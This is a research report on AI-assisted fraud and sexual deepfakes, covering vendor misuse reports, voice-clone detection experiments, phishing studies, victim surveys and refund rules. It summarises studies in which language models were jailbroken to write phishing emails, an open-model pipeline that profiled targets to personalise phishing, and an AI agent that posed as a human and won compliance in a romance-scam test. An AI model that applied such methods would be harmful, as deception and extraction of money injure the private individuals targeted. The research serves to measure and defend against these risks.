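OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish accounts of how criminals use their models. The companies can read their own logs, so they can identify the tool with certainty. In June 2025, OpenAI described a network, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages offering high pay for trivial online tasks. Recruits had to pay money in before they could collect their supposed earnings. Two months later, Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot that helped its users run romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, and its operators advertised Claude, Anthropic's model, for its emotionally intelligent replies.

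Both cases involve ordinary persuasion in large volumes. The models wrote, translated and adjusted messages for people who already had a scam to run. This help is much harder for a victim to notice than a cloned voice, so the FBI's complaints probably under-represent it. Many of the targets were private individuals, but the reports also describe harm to companies, including by North Korean workers who used AI to get and keep technical jobs under false identities.

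The companies choose which cases to publish and seldom reveal how many they missed. They have an interest in showing that their monitoring works and that their products do more good than harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to run them. Even if that is right, the estimate leaves out how much money was saved or lost, and one scammer can write to thousands of people.

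The larger difficulty is that developers of open models have no such logs, so they cannot compile equivalent reports. Suppose criminals run 1,000 scams with a closed model and 1,000 with an open one. If the closed provider detects one in ten, it can publish 100 cases, while the open model's developer can publish none. Anyone counting published cases would attribute all of the harm to the closed model, although half of it involved the open one.

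Evidence on sexual imagery can be biased in the opposite direction, because many adapters are public and closed providers' records are not. It therefore tends to overstate the role of open models, while evidence on fraud tends to understate it. A comparison of the two is not good evidence that criminals prefer open models for images and closed ones for fraud.

The type of product a provider offers also distorts its reports of misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic are best placed to see scams that depend on text, because their models mostly produce text. Open speech models such as Qwen3-TTS are better suited to imitating a relative, so the absence of voice-cloning cases from a text provider's report is very weak evidence of how often criminals clone voices.

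Investigators also cannot rely on what criminals say about their tools. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI system, actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Criminals may value a private model's reputation for never refusing requests or keeping logs, while using whatever is cheapest or works best.

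Seized computers would be better evidence than advertisements or company logs, because police could check which models were stored on them and which online services their owners had used. If police forces recorded this routinely and published totals, researchers could begin to estimate how much fraud depends on open models. Their sample would still leave out offenders who were not caught, including those who had used a local model to avoid being traced.

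## Experiments with cloned voices and machine-written scams

Unlike a bank or a police force, an experimenter knows which software produced a fake. Researchers have played cloned voices to thousands of listeners and sent machine-written scam emails to thousands of office workers, usually with a human version for comparison. Their results are good evidence that AI can deceive people, but much weaker evidence about open models, because most of the experimenters used closed tools.

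### Telling a clone from a real voice

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test, an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips, one at a time, as real or fake. About half of the clips were real, and the rest were made by 138 speech systems, some open and some commercial. Players spotted 71.2 per cent of the fakes, close to the 72.9 per cent in a 2021 version of the game that used older systems. But they accepted only 64.1 per cent of the real clips as real, down from 72.7 per cent. People seem to have grown more suspicious of all recordings without getting better at spotting fakes.

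Two other teams used ElevenLabs' closed voice-cloning service. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 people and asked 300 listeners to judge clips one at a time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 people and mixed the clones with real recordings of the same people. They then repeated the test with a third kind of clip, AI voices that were not clones of anyone.

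| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, first test | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, second test | 50 | 70% | 72% |

Lavan and colleagues' cloned voices were nearly as convincing as the real ones. The team made each clone from about four minutes of speech, while Barrington and colleagues used only two short readings. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned clips, which took away cues that listeners might have used. The team's invented voices passed as human only 39 per cent of the time in the second test, so the clones were much harder to detect.

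*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested listeners on the opening lines of scam calls, whereas most listening tests use neutral sentences. Half the lines were read by people and half by stock voices from Play.ht, another closed service. The 22 participants correctly identified a voice as human or AI 37.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study used only two human readers and two AI voices, so this result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general.

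Some recent results are more encouraging. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, a preregistered study by Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), found that listeners were significantly better than chance at telling real voices from AI ones. Listeners in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) mistook fully synthetic speech for partly synthetic speech, so they noticed that something was wrong but underestimated how much.

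### Recognising a particular person

A fraudster posing as a grandson needs a voice that sounds like the grandson, which is harder than sounding human. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of clips to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The speakers were 100 American public figures, and the clones came from Cartesia, a closed commercial system. Listeners answered "same" for 59 per cent of the pairs that matched a clone with its source, only ten points below the 69 per cent for two real recordings of one person. For recordings of two different people, the figure was 26 per cent.

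In an earlier test with 304 listeners, Barrington and colleagues put the figure for ElevenLabs clones at about 80 per cent. The two results are closer than they look because the earlier task was easier, with the typical listener matching every pair of real recordings correctly.

In nearly four-fifths of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not name the first speaker. Knowing her grandson's voice for years ought to help a grandmother, but the evidence on familiar voices is thin and not very reassuring. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, including one in which people who knew a professor's voice recognised a clone of it only 37 per cent of the time. But few people know a professor's voice as well as a relative's.

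Gohsen and colleagues also tested whether distraction makes people easier to fool. They cloned the voices of four newsreaders, after trying several open-source cloning systems, and gave 30 participants a light memory task to do while they listened. The task did not generally make participants worse at spotting the clones. But a memory task is a mild distraction compared with being told that a grandchild is in a police cell and needs money within the hour.

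### Open and commercial voice systems

Müller and Choong's game is the closest thing to a direct comparison of open and closed speech models, and in it the commercial voices were slightly more convincing than their nearest open rivals. Players spotted 61.3 per cent of the fakes from commercial systems and 65.9 per cent of those from systems that build up audio piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds up text. That design dominates open-source speech software. Players spotted 75 to 77 per cent of the fakes from two older or simpler designs.

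The gap is a rough guide at best, because Müller and Choong grouped the non-commercial systems by design rather than by licence. The piece-by-piece group includes VALL-E, whose weights Microsoft never published, while F5-TTS, which anyone can download, is in one of the easier groups. The commercial sample was also small. Players spotted 65.4 per cent of the fakes in the two hardest groups combined, which implies that only about a tenth of those 8,929 clips were commercial. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells voice cloning. Tang and Groh made some extra clones with CosyVoice 2, an open-weight model, but ten speakers and 60 pairs were too few to compare it with Cartesia.

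On this evidence, a criminal who wants a convincing voice does not need an open model. The listening tests show an effect of AI, but they give no reason to think that closing every speech model would remove it.

A closed service could still turn criminals away, but Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six commercial products lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Investigators had used the products to copy an employee's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat stronger checks. Consumer Reports later told the US Senate that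 many of the services neither collected identifying information about customers nor required users to read out a consent script. OpenAI had been more cautious and held back its own cloning tool, Voice Engine.

An open model removes few obstacles when a commercial service only requires users to tick a box. Its main advantage for a criminal is that he has no account for a company to suspend, whereas ElevenLabs suspended an account after the fake Biden calls.

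### Emails written for one reader

The largest experiment on scam emails tailored to each reader used open models. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails, which trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. The researchers started with only the email addresses of staff at a German university. A program searched the web for each address, one model picked out the relevant facts, a second wrote a short profile, and a third chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. All the models ran on the researchers' own hardware, and each email cost about three US cents and took about 45 seconds to produce.

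The researchers sent emails to 7,741 people as part of the university's phishing training. Ten per cent of those sent a personalised AI email clicked on the link. The click rate was 3.7 per cent for a generic email drafted by GPT-4o and 4.1 per cent for a generic one written by a person. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each target got 24.2 per cent to click, but had only 100 targets.

Czybik and colleagues say AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but that figure compares different kinds of people. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online. Some staff who did have such information also received generic emails, and click rates in those small groups ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, averaging about 6. Compared with that average, personalisation raised the click rate by roughly 70 per cent.

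Czybik and colleagues fine-tuned their open email-writing model on examples from GPT-4o, a closed model. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. The experiment assumed an attacker who avoids cloud services to stay hidden. The results suggest that open models let such an attacker stay hidden and that their output, though somewhat worse, is already good enough to be useful.

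In a smaller test, phishing emails written by closed models drew clicks at the same rate as emails by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. Twelve per cent clicked on ordinary phishing emails, 54 per cent on emails by human experts, 54 per cent on fully automated ones and 56 per cent on automated ones that a person had edited. With about 25 people per group, each of the three higher rates could be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. The automated emails clearly outperformed ordinary phishing, but the test is too small to establish that they match the work of human experts.

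More personal detail does not always help the attacker. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of workplace detail. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28 per cent, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants knew the emails were simulated, so their answers are better evidence of what sounds plausible than of what they would do at work. Czybik and colleagues, who measured real clicks, found that staff with the most public information about them were the least likely to fall for a personalised email.

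Office workers are protected by their employers' defences. Heiding and Lermen (2025) ran a test closer to the situation of a private victim in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sending one to three AI-written emails each to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them, or 11 per cent, clicked at least once. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show that AI made the volunteers more vulnerable. It also doesn't show that older people are unusually easy to fool, since the click rate per email was 4.5 per cent, close to the rate for generic emails sent to the university staff.

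Heiding and Lermen give results by model, which allows a crude comparison. Models from Meta and DeepSeek, which both publish weights, wrote 131 of the emails, and these got eight clicks. The closed models Grok, Claude and GPT wrote 138, which got four. Chance could easily produce that difference, and all eight clicks on the open-weight models' emails were on Meta's.

### A week of conversation

A romance scam needs trust that builds over weeks. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 participants that they would message two people for seven days, but one of the two was an AI agent. Participants reported more trust in the agent than in the human, and 46 per cent complied with the agent's request, compared with 18 per cent for the human's. That is about ten people against four, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The result also depends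 heavily on the skill of the human operators, and a professional scammer might have done better.

AI may help scammers even if it is no more persuasive than a person, as long as it is cheaper. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in South-East Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent found targets and built up trust by text, and senior staff then took over to extract money. Automating the first stage would let a gang hold many more conversations at once. It could then reach potential victims who are now protected because gangs can attempt only so many scams, and nearly all of these people would be private individuals.

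The experiment did not compare open models with closed ones. Gressel and colleagues focused on conversational models that developers usually reach through a provider's programming interface, and found that commercial models readily posed as human. They also ran three widely used content filters over romance-scam conversations, and the filters flagged none of them. Friendly messages look harmless one at a time. Filters like these would give a closed provider little advantage over no control at all, though it could still examine whole accounts for signs of fraud.

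### From a fooled listener to lost money

Each of these experiments measures one step of a fraud. In an invented example, a gang telephones 10,000 people and 2,000 stay on the line. If 60 per cent of those believe the voice, and 5 per cent of the believers send money, 60 people make a payment. If banks block half of the payments, 30 people lose money. The number of victims would rise to 40 if a better clone convinced 80 per cent, or fall to 15 if the clone stayed the same and banks blocked three-quarters of the payments. A listening test measures only the share of listeners who believe the voice, so it is a poor guide to losses.

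People may be easier or harder to fool in a real scam than in an experiment. Participants in a detection test know that some of the voices are fake, and the university staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Real victims get no such warning, which should make them easier to fool. But a real victim can ask the caller a question that only her grandson could answer, while a listener judging a five-second clip cannot. Because these differences have opposite effects, nobody can simply adjust the laboratory rates to estimate the real one. Britain's falling impersonation losses also show that better fakes need not mean more stolen money.

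### Defences that do not depend on a good ear

Training people to tell fake speech from real speech has produced small gains at most. In Müller and Choong's game, where players learned the right answer after every clip, accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds and 71 per cent after fifteen. Some of that rise may come from weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

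Müller and Choong's automatic detector did better than human listeners and was right 94.5 per cent of the time, though such detectors often do worse on systems they were not trained on. Its accuracy was lowest, at 83.7 per cent, on the piece-by-piece design common in open-source software, and above 90 per cent on commercial voices. Human listeners showed the reverse pattern. Open models may therefore pose a greater risk to an institution that relies on a detector than to a person who relies on hearing.

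A detector's false alarms also create work. If a bank's call centre takes 100,000 calls a day and 100 of them are fake, a detector that correctly identifies 94.5 per cent of both fake and genuine calls catches about 94 fakes and wrongly flags about 5,500 genuine customers. A bank can pay staff to make further checks on those customers, but a person whose detector wrongly flagged one in 18 of her family's calls would soon switch it off.

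Firms are better off assuming that someone will be fooled. The university's spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in an experiment by Czybik and colleagues, who recommend measures that limit the damage after a click, such as a second login step and accounts that can reach only what their owner needs. For payments, a firm can require staff to call back on a number already on file and to get a colleague's approval. Both measures work however good the clone is. A firm can also add a liveness check, in which software tries to confirm that the face on camera belongs to a person who is really there. This works only if the software can detect the fake, and the Hong Kong criminals who beat facial recognition at least 20 times show that a bank's software can fail to do so.

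Some of these defences are free for a private person. She can hang up and ring her grandson, or ask for a password the family agreed on beforehand. Neither check depends on how the voice sounds. But she has no rule that requires her to check, and nobody calmer to help her. The caller will try to keep her on the line and tell her to speak to nobody. An accounts clerk in the same position can say that company policy requires him to check.

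It is hard to measure whether people use such defences under pressure. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment on AI-generated warnings in which participants watched a video of a fake prosecutor's call and reported their reactions, including whether they would hang up. Watching such a call is much less frightening than receiving one.

For a private person, the second approver of a payment is usually the bank. In Heiding and Lermen's test, one of the older volunteers who clicked on an AI-written email was an 85-year-old retired physician. He told them he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

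## What victims report in surveys and interviews

A bank can decline a suspicious payment, but nobody has similar power to stop a boy from making a fake nude of a classmate. Surveys and interviews reach some victims whom loss statistics and counts of models and posts miss. They are better evidence of what the abuse does to people than of how many people it affects.

### How many people say they are victims

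In May and June 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Australia, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, about intimate images made or shared without consent. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2.2 per cent had been victims of "deepfake pornography", meaning that someone had made it of them, shared it or threatened to share it. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), which uses the same survey, reports that 22.6 per cent had experienced some kind of image abuse since turning 18, and that 8.0 per cent said someone had digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way.

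Only the 2.2 per cent is specific to AI, and it counts only videos. The researchers asked people who reported an altered image whether it was a video, and only those who said yes were asked whether it was a deepfake. A woman whose colleague had put her holiday photograph through a nudification service would be counted in the 8.0 per cent but not in the 2.2. The 8.0 per cent also includes pictures made by hand in Photoshop. The share of adults who knew of an AI-made sexual image of themselves in mid-2023 was therefore probably between the two.

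Two later surveys asked young people about deepfakes in general, not only videos. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, published *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* in 2025. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives early results from a project with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
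|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries, 2023 | A sexual image of them altered by any digital means, since age 18 | 8.0% |
| Umbach and colleagues | The same adults | A deepfake video of them made, shared or threatened, since age 18 | 2.2% |
| Thorn | About 770 Americans aged 13 to 17, 2024 | Deepfake nudes of them | 6% |
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries | Sexual deepfakes made from their images, in the past year | Up to 4% |

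UNICEF's statement says that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" such abuse, but that figure is an estimate from a survey of about 11,000 children. The researchers multiplied each country's survey rate by its number of children online. Suppose a country has 8 million of these children and 40 of the 1,000 in the sample say yes. The estimate is then 320,000 victims, and each yes stands for 8,000 children. Sampling error alone would put the true figure anywhere from about 220,000 to 420,000. The method is standard, and 1.2 million is a reasonable estimate of scale.

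The figure also predates Grok's photo-editing feature and most of the newer video models. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), which uses data from ten countries in the same project, says the surveys ended in early 2025.

In the ten-country survey, 1.6 per cent of men and 0.7 per cent of women said that someone had made deepfake pornography of them, although nearly all the targets that researchers find on hosting platforms and forums are women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that extortion explains part of this discrepancy, because an extortionist may never post the picture publicly. He has to tell his victim about it, whereas a man who makes pictures of a colleague for his own use has every reason to keep them secret. Surveys therefore detect extortion more easily than secret image-making, and they probably miss more women than men.

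### Errors in both directions

Victims who don't know they are victims are probably the largest source of undercounting, but those who do know may also stay silent. Between 71 and 89 per cent of those who qualified for the ten-country survey finished it, depending on the country, and some may have dropped out because the subject was painful. In the United States, 3.0 per cent chose "prefer not to say" for every question about being a victim, more than the 2.2 per cent who reported a deepfake. The researchers kept those who declined to answer in the total, in effect counting them as non-victims.

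Thorn recruited teenagers for its survey through their parents or carers, who had to give consent, so a girl who had hidden a fake nude of herself from her parents might well not report it in the survey either.

Mistaken answers have the opposite effect, and they matter more when the thing measured is rare. If 1 per cent of non-victims wrongly said yes, a true rate of 1.2 per cent would appear as 2.2 per cent. The ten-country survey has some protection against this, since respondents reached the deepfake question only after saying yes to earlier ones, and YouGov removed bots and people who answered too fast. Even so, a survey of this kind can't establish whether the rate in one country is 2 or 3 per cent.

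People also misremember. A third of people aged 25 to 34 reported some form of image abuse since turning 18, compared with 13.5 per cent of those aged 65 and over, who had been adults for far longer. Most of the gap must reflect growing up with smartphones, but some older people may have forgotten an incident or no longer think of it as abuse. UNICEF asked only about the past year, which reduces forgetting. But people often remember an event as more recent than it was, which inflates a one-year figure.

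### What the abuse does to people

In the best-known interview study, published in 2021, McGlynn and colleagues spoke to 75 people about image-based sexual abuse. Fontana and colleagues summarise the harm as going beyond immediate distress to isolation, "social rupture" and "existential threat". Social rupture is a break between the victim's life before and after the abuse. Existential threat is the lasting sense that the pictures could resurface at any time.

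Those interviews took place before Stable Diffusion existed. Researchers and campaigners apply the findings to AI-generated images, and many of them probably do apply. A fake can be copied and reposted as easily as a real photograph, and an employer or relative who sees it may not know it is fake. Other findings may not apply. Someone whose former partner shares a real picture has been betrayed by a person she trusted with it, while the victim of a fake may never have met whoever made it. She can truthfully say that the picture is fake, which helps if people believe her, but she can't protect herself by never taking intimate photographs.

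Respondents in the ten-country survey also saw a modest difference. On a scale from −2 ("definitely should not be a crime") to 2, they scored sharing a real intimate image 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person. Most of them had never been victims, so the result mainly reflects what onlookers think. The same caution applies to Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth*, in which 84 per cent called deepfake nudes harmful and gave reasons such as emotional distress and damage to reputation.

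In the ten-country survey, about 61 per cent of victims reported at least one kind of harm from their most significant experience, and a third said their mental health had suffered. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health and twice as likely to say that the same person had abused them in other ways. A Polish woman was "terrified that the material would be made public", and an American woman said she had started drinking more heavily to suppress the shame. The questionnaire had no box for "no impact", so people who felt there had been none had to write that in. Of the 274 people who wrote in a further answer about harm, 74 per cent said there had been none.

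These results combine every kind of image abuse, and Umbach and colleagues do not give separate figures for altered images. The share of deepfake victims who suffer mental harm could therefore be lower than a third, since some fakes are crude, or higher, since a fake can show things the victim never did.

There is less evidence of lost work. The survey found some damage to victims' professional lives, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that people who post fakes often add identifying information, which can lead to harassment and stalking as well as humiliation among people the victim knows. Withdrawal from public life is a particular worry for women in politics. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 search by the American Sunlight Project, a research and campaign group, that found tens of thousands of AI-generated intimate images of members of Congress. Twenty-five of the 26 people depicted were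 women. A search for images can't measure how many women decided not to stand for office because of them.

Some of the harm falls on people who have never been targeted. In the ten-country survey, a Danish woman said it was hard not to wonder whether she was already a victim without knowing it. A quarter of the children surveyed in UNICEF Innocenti's ten countries worried about people using AI to make fake sexual images.

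The Home Office estimates that the emotional harm, lost work and health care from an average fraud against an individual together cost more than the money stolen. Fraud victims, like victims of image abuse, may also feel too ashamed to tell anyone. But a refund can end the financial part of the harm from fraud, and the criminal usually has no further hold over someone who has stopped paying, while compensating a victim of image abuse does not stop the picture from circulating.

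### The work of getting a picture removed

A defrauded customer can make one call to her bank, which traces the payment and decides whether to refund her. The victim of a sexual deepfake has to do most of the equivalent work herself. She has to find the copies, often by searching sites she would rather not visit, and report them to each site separately. If the picture has reached her school or workplace, she may also have to persuade people there that it is fake. An American woman in the ten-country survey asked how anyone could "prove it's not them".

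Many victims never report the abuse. Of the victims in that survey, 39 per cent had reported it to the police, an online-safety agency, a website or a search engine, 14 per cent had told only friends, family or someone else they knew, and 31 per cent had told nobody. The rest declined to answer. For every action on the researchers' list, more of those who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful. Some victims saw no grounds for complaint. "Nothing was ever posted online, so I couldn't do anything," a Dutch woman said. A child may need an adult to complain for her, but on average only 12 per cent of the parents in UNICEF Innocenti's survey had ever used AI.

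Websites can act quickly when they have a reason to. In a 2024 audit by Qiwei and colleagues, cited by Fontana and colleagues, X acted on copyright complaints but not on reports of non-consensual nudity. The audit covered one platform at one time, but it is strong evidence that X's failure to remove the images was not technical. But copyright is a poor substitute for a working complaints procedure, because it normally belongs to whoever took the photograph. A woman may have a claim if someone alters her selfie, but not if they alter a photograph a friend took of her.

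Later evidence is less direct but gives little sign of improvement. A 2026 study by Qiwei and colleagues of people who had reported intimate images, also cited by Fontana and colleagues, found the platforms' procedures opaque, hostile and often ineffective. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three sites until September 2025 and saw no evidence of takedowns, but the American duty to remove images on request had not yet taken effect.

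Fontana and colleagues' data allow a rough check on X. They collected 51,477 Grok conversations with images in early 2026, but could not analyse 1,436 of them because the pictures were gone, probably because users had deleted them or X had moderated them. Even if X removed all 1,436 for being abusive, the pictures in another 1,526 conversations, which the researchers confirmed were abusive, stayed up long enough for them to download. Repeating the 2024 audit with the removal duty in force would be a much better test.

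British children have a simpler route through Report Remove, a service of the helpline Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation. They can report a sexual image of themselves to one organisation, which then tries to get it taken down. Like a bank's fraud department, the service spreads the cost of expertise over many people.

### Why the harm has no agreed price

Economists can put a price on distress. One common method estimates how many victims suffer, how badly and for how long, and multiplies the result by the value of a year in full health. Suppose that a third of victims lose a tenth of their quality of life for six months, and that a healthy year is worth £60,000. The average harm is then £1,000 per victim:

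1/3 × 1/10 × 1/2 × £60,000 = £1,000

If the fear of reposting lasts five years, the same calculation gives £10,000. Choosing between the two figures would require following victims for years, and the surveys asked each person only once. The figures are invented, but real estimates would face the same difficulty, because how long the harm lasts depends partly on copies that neither the victim nor the researcher can find.

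It is also unclear whose harm to count. The method gives a value of zero for a woman who never learns about the pictures, while UNICEF regards any child whose image is used this way as directly victimised. The method also leaves out a woman who stays off social media as a precaution, because nobody has made a picture of her. An official estimate could still be useful if it stated these choices openly, since leaving the harm out of the accounts altogether values it at zero.

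### New harm with no institution relieved

No bank or insurer was covering the cost of sexual deepfakes before image generators became common, so any growth in the number of victims adds new harm rather than shifting an existing cost from institutions to victims. Some institutions also have new expenses, because schools have to investigate incidents and helplines have to answer more calls.

Reports from victims suggest that misuse is growing. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. That is about twice the rate, though some of the increase may be because more children have heard of the service.

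American surveys are less clear. Thorn (2024) found that about one in ten minors aged 9 to 17 knew of friends or classmates who had used AI to make nudes of other children. In a survey a year later, one in ten teenagers said they personally knew a victim. The two figures are hard to compare because the questions and age groups differed. Answers about other people are also a poor guide to the number of victims, because everyone in a year group of 200 may know about the same girl.

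Part of the growth in deepfakes may replace older kinds of abuse, since a man who would once have secretly filmed a woman can now fabricate the picture instead. Private individuals bear the harm either way. The surveys cannot show how much of this harm to attribute to open models. The young people who told Thorn they had made deepfake nudes said they found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media, and someone who sees only an app or the finished picture cannot tell which model produced it.

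## Laws that decide who pays

The law can move a loss from a victim to somebody else, whichever model produced the fake. Payment fraud laws increasingly do this by making banks refund their customers. Laws on sexual images mostly punish offenders and get pictures taken down, so victims still bear the harm they have already suffered.

### One £10,000 loss under five sets of rules

Suppose a retired woman hears a copy of her grandson's voice asking for money and transfers £10,000, or the local equivalent, to another account in the same country. How much she gets back depends on where she lives. In the EU, it will also depend on whose voice the caller copied.

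| Rules | Grandson's voice | Bank employee's voice | Who pays any refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | At least £9,900 | At least £9,900 | Her bank and the receiving bank, half each |
| United States (Regulation E) | No right to a refund | No right to a refund | Nobody |
| EU (not yet in force) | Usually nothing | Everything | Her bank |
| Australia | Only if a firm broke its duties | Only if a firm broke its duties | The firm at fault |
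| Singapore | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, describes the refund rules that took effect in Britain in October 2024. The victim's bank must normally refund her within five business days but may withhold up to £100, and the bank that received the money pays half of the refund. If she lost £10,000 and her bank withheld the full £100, each bank would pay £4,950.

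A bank can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, unless she was vulnerable in a way that made it hard to protect herself. It doesn't have to refund more than £85,000, so someone who lost £100,000 might have to bear £15,000 of the loss. The rules also cover only transfers between British accounts. If the caller had persuaded the woman to send her £10,000 abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange, neither bank would owe her anything. Seers reports in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* that Britain was still the only country to require refunds for authorised fraud in June 2026.

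In the United States, Regulation E protects people against transfers that somebody else makes without their authority. The woman made this transfer herself, so she has no claim. If the same voice had persuaded her to read out a passcode and the caller had then used it to move the money, the transfer would count as unauthorised, and she would lose at most $50 if she told her bank within two business days. PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced bills that would give banks more flexibility to fight payment fraud, which is different from requiring them to refund victims.

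The EU has nearly finished a new payment services regulation. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Under the agreement described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank must refund a customer in full when a fraudster poses as one of its employees, if the customer tells both the bank and the police.

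That rule doesn't cover a caller who poses as a grandson. The victim might still recover some money if her bank failed to monitor payments properly, because the regulation links such failures to refunds, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Most of the rules start to apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so late 2028 at the earliest.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework took effect on 1 July 2026 and makes banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms legally accountable for preventing scams (Gupta, 2026, *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention*). It covers more kinds of business than the British rules, but it does not automatically refund victims. The woman would have to show that a firm had broken its duties, for example that her bank had ignored obvious warning signs.

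Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, covers phishing in which a thief uses details that a victim entered on a fake website. If the bank failed in its duties, it bears the loss. If the bank complied but a telecoms company failed to block scam texts, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes payments that victims make themselves, so it doesn't cover most scams in Singapore.

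None of these five sets of rules depends on which software made the voice, so the victim's refund is the same whether the criminal used an open model or a closed one. Software may matter when a fraudster deceives a customer's AI agent instead of the customer. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, asks who should bear the loss in that case. Rules that depend on whether a person authorised a payment do not clearly settle the question.

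### Why Britain has two refund rates

British banks refunded 88 per cent of in-scope losses in the first year of the rules. The rate was the same over the first 18 months, when they paid out £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Yet victims got back only about 61 per cent of all authorised losses that UK Finance recorded in 2025.

Most of the difference comes from what each figure leaves out. Customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and the 88 per cent covers only the 301,500 that qualified. Some of the others were never fraud, such as disputes with a genuine trader over poor work. But the 61 per cent also includes fraud that the rules exclude, such as payments abroad and losses by larger businesses. It is therefore closer to the share of stolen money that victims typically get back, while the 88 per cent mainly reflects how fully banks pay the claims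 they accept as qualifying.

It is less clear how much the rules raised refunds. Frontier Economics found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent, a rise worth £39 million a year to customers. But in UK Finance's figures for personal accounts, the share fell from 68 per cent in 2023 to 64 per cent in 2025.

One reason may be that the datasets cover different firms. Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 they returned 68 per cent of losses, while firms outside the code returned 17 per cent. The new rules therefore made the biggest difference to customers of firms outside the code, and Frontier Economics deliberately included those firms.

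The mix of scams also changed between 2023 and 2025, with investment scams growing from about a quarter of personal losses to two-fifths. Over the same period, the share of losses returned to personal customers rose from 67 to 80 per cent for purchase scams but fell from 57 to 49 per cent for investment scams. Victims of investment scams may have watched a fake video of a celebrity recommending a sham fund, so refunds are lowest for the type of scam in which convincing synthetic media might help criminals most.

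A time limit could widen this gap. Victims must claim within 13 months of the payment, but a claims company told Frontier Economics that its investment-fraud clients took up to 18 months on average to report a scam. The review covered only the first 12 months of the rules, so it could not show how many people will miss the deadline.

Refunds also vary by firm, from 21 to 94 per cent of losses, although some of that range reflects differences in record-keeping. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that exception. In a January 2025 survey, only half of victims had asked for their money back, and only 24 per cent of consumers knew that the policy existed.

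### Whether banks' defences improved

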